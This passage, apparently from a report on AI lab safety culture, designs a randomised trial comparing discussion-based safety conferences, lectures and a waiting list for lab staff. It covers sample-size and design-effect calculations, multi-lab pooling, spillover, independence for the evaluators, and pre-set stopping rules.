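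The lectures are needed because conference participants could do better than the waiting list for reasons unrelated to discussion. They spend ten hours thinking about safety, learn some useful principles and are reminded every month that the subject matters to their managers. Reminders alone can have an effect. Ho and colleagues describe a later phishing study in which employees who only received e-mails warning of consequences for future failures did as well as those who received training.

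The lecturer should be as capable as the conference moderators. The lecture can describe the same failures, but the lecturer would explain each decision instead of asking the audience to make it. Any difference between the groups would then come mainly from deciding and discussing. Cochrane considers this kind of comparison more valuable than another trial against no teaching, which would be unlikely to change its findings.

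If the conference and lecture groups do equally well, only a comparison with the waiting-list group can show whether both programmes helped or neither did.

Evaluators should compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who missed most sessions. In the Californian experiment, employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later simulated phishing email, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that more careful people may have been more likely to finish the training. The Botswana ethics trial had the same weakness.

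### How many people the trial would need

The calculation below is for a comparison of two groups. All its inputs are assumptions, because nobody has run such a trial at an AI lab:

- 24 teams of 10 people, with 12 teams in each group
- a correlation of 0.1 between the scores of people in the same team
- an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a two-sided 5% test
- 60% correct decisions without training

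The calculation has to allow for the resemblance between teammates. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (people per team − 1) × correlation = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

The 240 participants therefore count as about 240 / 1.9 = 126 independent people, or 63 in each group. The smallest effect that the trial could reliably detect is:

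d = √(2 × 7.85 / 63) ≈ 0.50

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², where the two values are for the 5% test and the 80% chance of detection. An effect as large as the 0.79 average for after-action reviews would be easy to detect, but those reviews have advantages that a conference lacks.

A more typical effect is much smaller. The average gain in the Cochrane review would raise correct decisions from 60% to about 66.8%. If each person made one decision, the number needed in each group would be:

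7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.668 × 0.332) / 0.068² ≈ 785

Multiplying by the design effect gives about 1,490 people in each group, or roughly 300 teams in total. Few labs, if any, have that many suitable teams. A single lab could therefore detect a large training effect but probably not a typical one.

The assumed gain may also be too optimistic. The median gain in the Cochrane review was only 4 points, and a trial would need about 4,400 people in each group to detect that. *The effectiveness of training strategies to improve healthcare provider practices*, a review of studies in low- and middle-income countries, found a median gain from group training of 7.3 points, similar to the assumed one. But both medians come from comparisons with no training, so the difference between a conference and a lecture could well be smaller.

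The correlation within teams is also uncertain. In *Better organized care via care pathways*, a study of 144 hospital teams, it ranged from about 0.10 to 0.26 for staff ratings of how well their care was organised. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* notes that correlations tend to be higher for what staff do than for what happens to patients. The smallest detectable effect at one lab rises from 0.50 to 0.61 if the correlation is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and falls to 0.44 if it is 0.05. A pilot could give a rough estimate of the correlation.

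Adding teams helps more than adding people to existing teams. Doubling each team to 20 people would let the lab detect an effect as small as 0.44, while doubling the number of teams to 48 would let it detect one as small as 0.35. Keeping the waiting list as a third group of 12 teams would require 36 teams in total. Splitting 24 teams three ways would raise the smallest detectable effect to 0.61, so a lab with only 24 teams should probably leave out the waiting list. It would then learn which format is better, but not whether either is better than nothing.

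With so few teams, some common statistical methods produce too many false positives. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* suggests comparing team averages when there are very few teams. With 24 teams, a standard test of this kind raises the smallest detectable effect slightly, to about 0.52. The comparison groups may also differ by chance at the start, so the evaluators should split the testing, training and product teams evenly between them.

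### Repeated measurements and several labs

A lab can measure the programme's effect more precisely with the same teams by giving each person several files and testing everyone before and after the programme. Using more files reduces the effect of chance on each person's score. The first test shows which teams were already good, so the evaluators can adjust for that. According to *Cluster randomized trials utilizing primary care electronic health records*, this adjustment multiplies the design effect by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between scores before and after. In the two medical trials the paper describes, r ranged from about 0.4 for blood pressure to more than 0.8 for antibiotic prescribing.

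The table compares two groups of equal size. It assumes that r is 0.7 for team averages, and that two decisions have a correlation of 0.3 if the same person makes them and 0.1 if two teammates make them.

| Design | Smallest improvement the trial could reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 24 teams, one file per person | From 60% to 82% |
| 24 teams, six files per person | From 60% to 79% |
| 24 teams, six files before and six after | From 60% to 74% |
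| 120 teams at five labs, six files before and six after | From 60% to 66.4% |

Extra files bring only a modest gain because they don't reduce the similarity between teammates. The first test helps more, but one lab could still detect only an improvement at least about twice as large as the Cochrane average. Five labs with 24 teams each could detect the average improvement. If r were only 0.4, however, the smallest improvement one lab could detect would be a rise to 77%, and five labs could no longer detect the average improvement.

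In a joint trial, labs can share the files without revealing how they train their own models, because the files describe invented products. The evaluators would randomise teams within each lab, so a difference between companies could not be mistaken for an effect of the conference.

Labs in a joint trial would have to run the programme in much the same way. Zanin and colleagues describe a trial of emergency training in Scottish maternity units, covering more than 87,000 births, in which the trainers' qualifications and methods varied from place to place. The trial found no significant benefit, but this variation may have hidden one. The labs should therefore train their moderators together and let the evaluators watch some sessions.

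### Spillover, turnover and changing tools

People in the conference group will talk to colleagues who attend the lectures. If a third of the benefit spreads to the lecture group this way, the difference between the groups shrinks by a third and the trial needs 2.25 times as many people. The evaluators should treat teams that work closely together as one unit, even though this reduces the number of units. The lab should wait until the trial ends to circulate the discussions more widely.

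If a conference discovers a fault, such as a broken monitor, the lab should fix it for everyone, including the comparison groups. Comparing the groups won't show this benefit, because they will all share it. The organisers should therefore keep a separate list of repairs and note which ones an ordinary postmortem had already proposed.

Conferences also create new groups. If 12 teams attend in four audiences of 30, people in the same audience hear the same arguments and may become more alike, which would give the trial less information than the calculation assumes. Rotating the moderators would at least prevent one very good or very bad moderator from determining an audience's results.

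Staff turnover would affect the interpretation of the results more than the statistics. If two people in every team of ten left, the smallest detectable effect would rise only from 0.50 to 0.53. But people may leave because managers ignored their concerns, and a team could then appear content because its critics had gone. The evaluators should ask leavers to complete the final files before they go, and should count anyone who changes teams as part of their original group.

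The tools staff use will almost certainly change during the year. A new AI agent might find planted flaws that staff used to miss, which would raise scores in every group. Comparing groups tested at the same time removes most of this effect. Participants should have their usual tools, since a test without them wouldn't reflect how they now work. The evaluators should also test the agent on each file without staff involved. If it finds every flaw, the files mainly measure whether staff ask it and believe the answer.

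### The lab's interest in a good result

A lab that has spent a year on conferences and the people who designed them will want them to work, and a favourable result would help the lab with regulators and customers. The outside evaluators should therefore control the random assignment, and their fee should not depend on the findings. Before the first session, they should publish the main outcome measure, the method of analysis and the results that would count as success or failure.

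The lab should have no veto over publication. If it removes confidential details, the evaluators should be as free to disclose the removal as METR was in its November 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report.

Only the evaluators should see individual scores. The Californian health system assured employees that their results would not affect their employment, and a lab should promise the same, because people who fear for their jobs have a strong reason to share answers.

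### When to stop

The lab has to choose its thresholds in advance, and they depend partly on what it thinks an hour of staff time is worth. A reasonable set of rules would be:

- Stop at once if the conference group does clearly worse than either of the others, or if managers punish anyone for something said at a conference.
- Switch to lectures if the conference group makes no more correct decisions than the lecture group at the end of the year.
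- End both programmes if neither group does better than the waiting list.
- Ignore high ratings when applying these rules.

The second rule puts the burden of proof on the conference because lectures take less work. It does not require proof that conferences are useless, which one lab could not obtain. Even with six files before and six after, a 24-team trial would have a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points.

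The rule will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. If conferences really produced 6.8 points more correct decisions than lectures, the lab would have about a 9% chance of seeing no advantage and stopping them. If conferences had no advantage, the lab would stop them only about half the time. After a small lead, the lab should therefore continue the conferences for one more year, with new files and a fixed end date, rather than make them permanent. The five-lab trial would give a clearer result. If it found no difference, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points, and labs that don't think a gain smaller than that is worth the extra preparation should switch to lectures.
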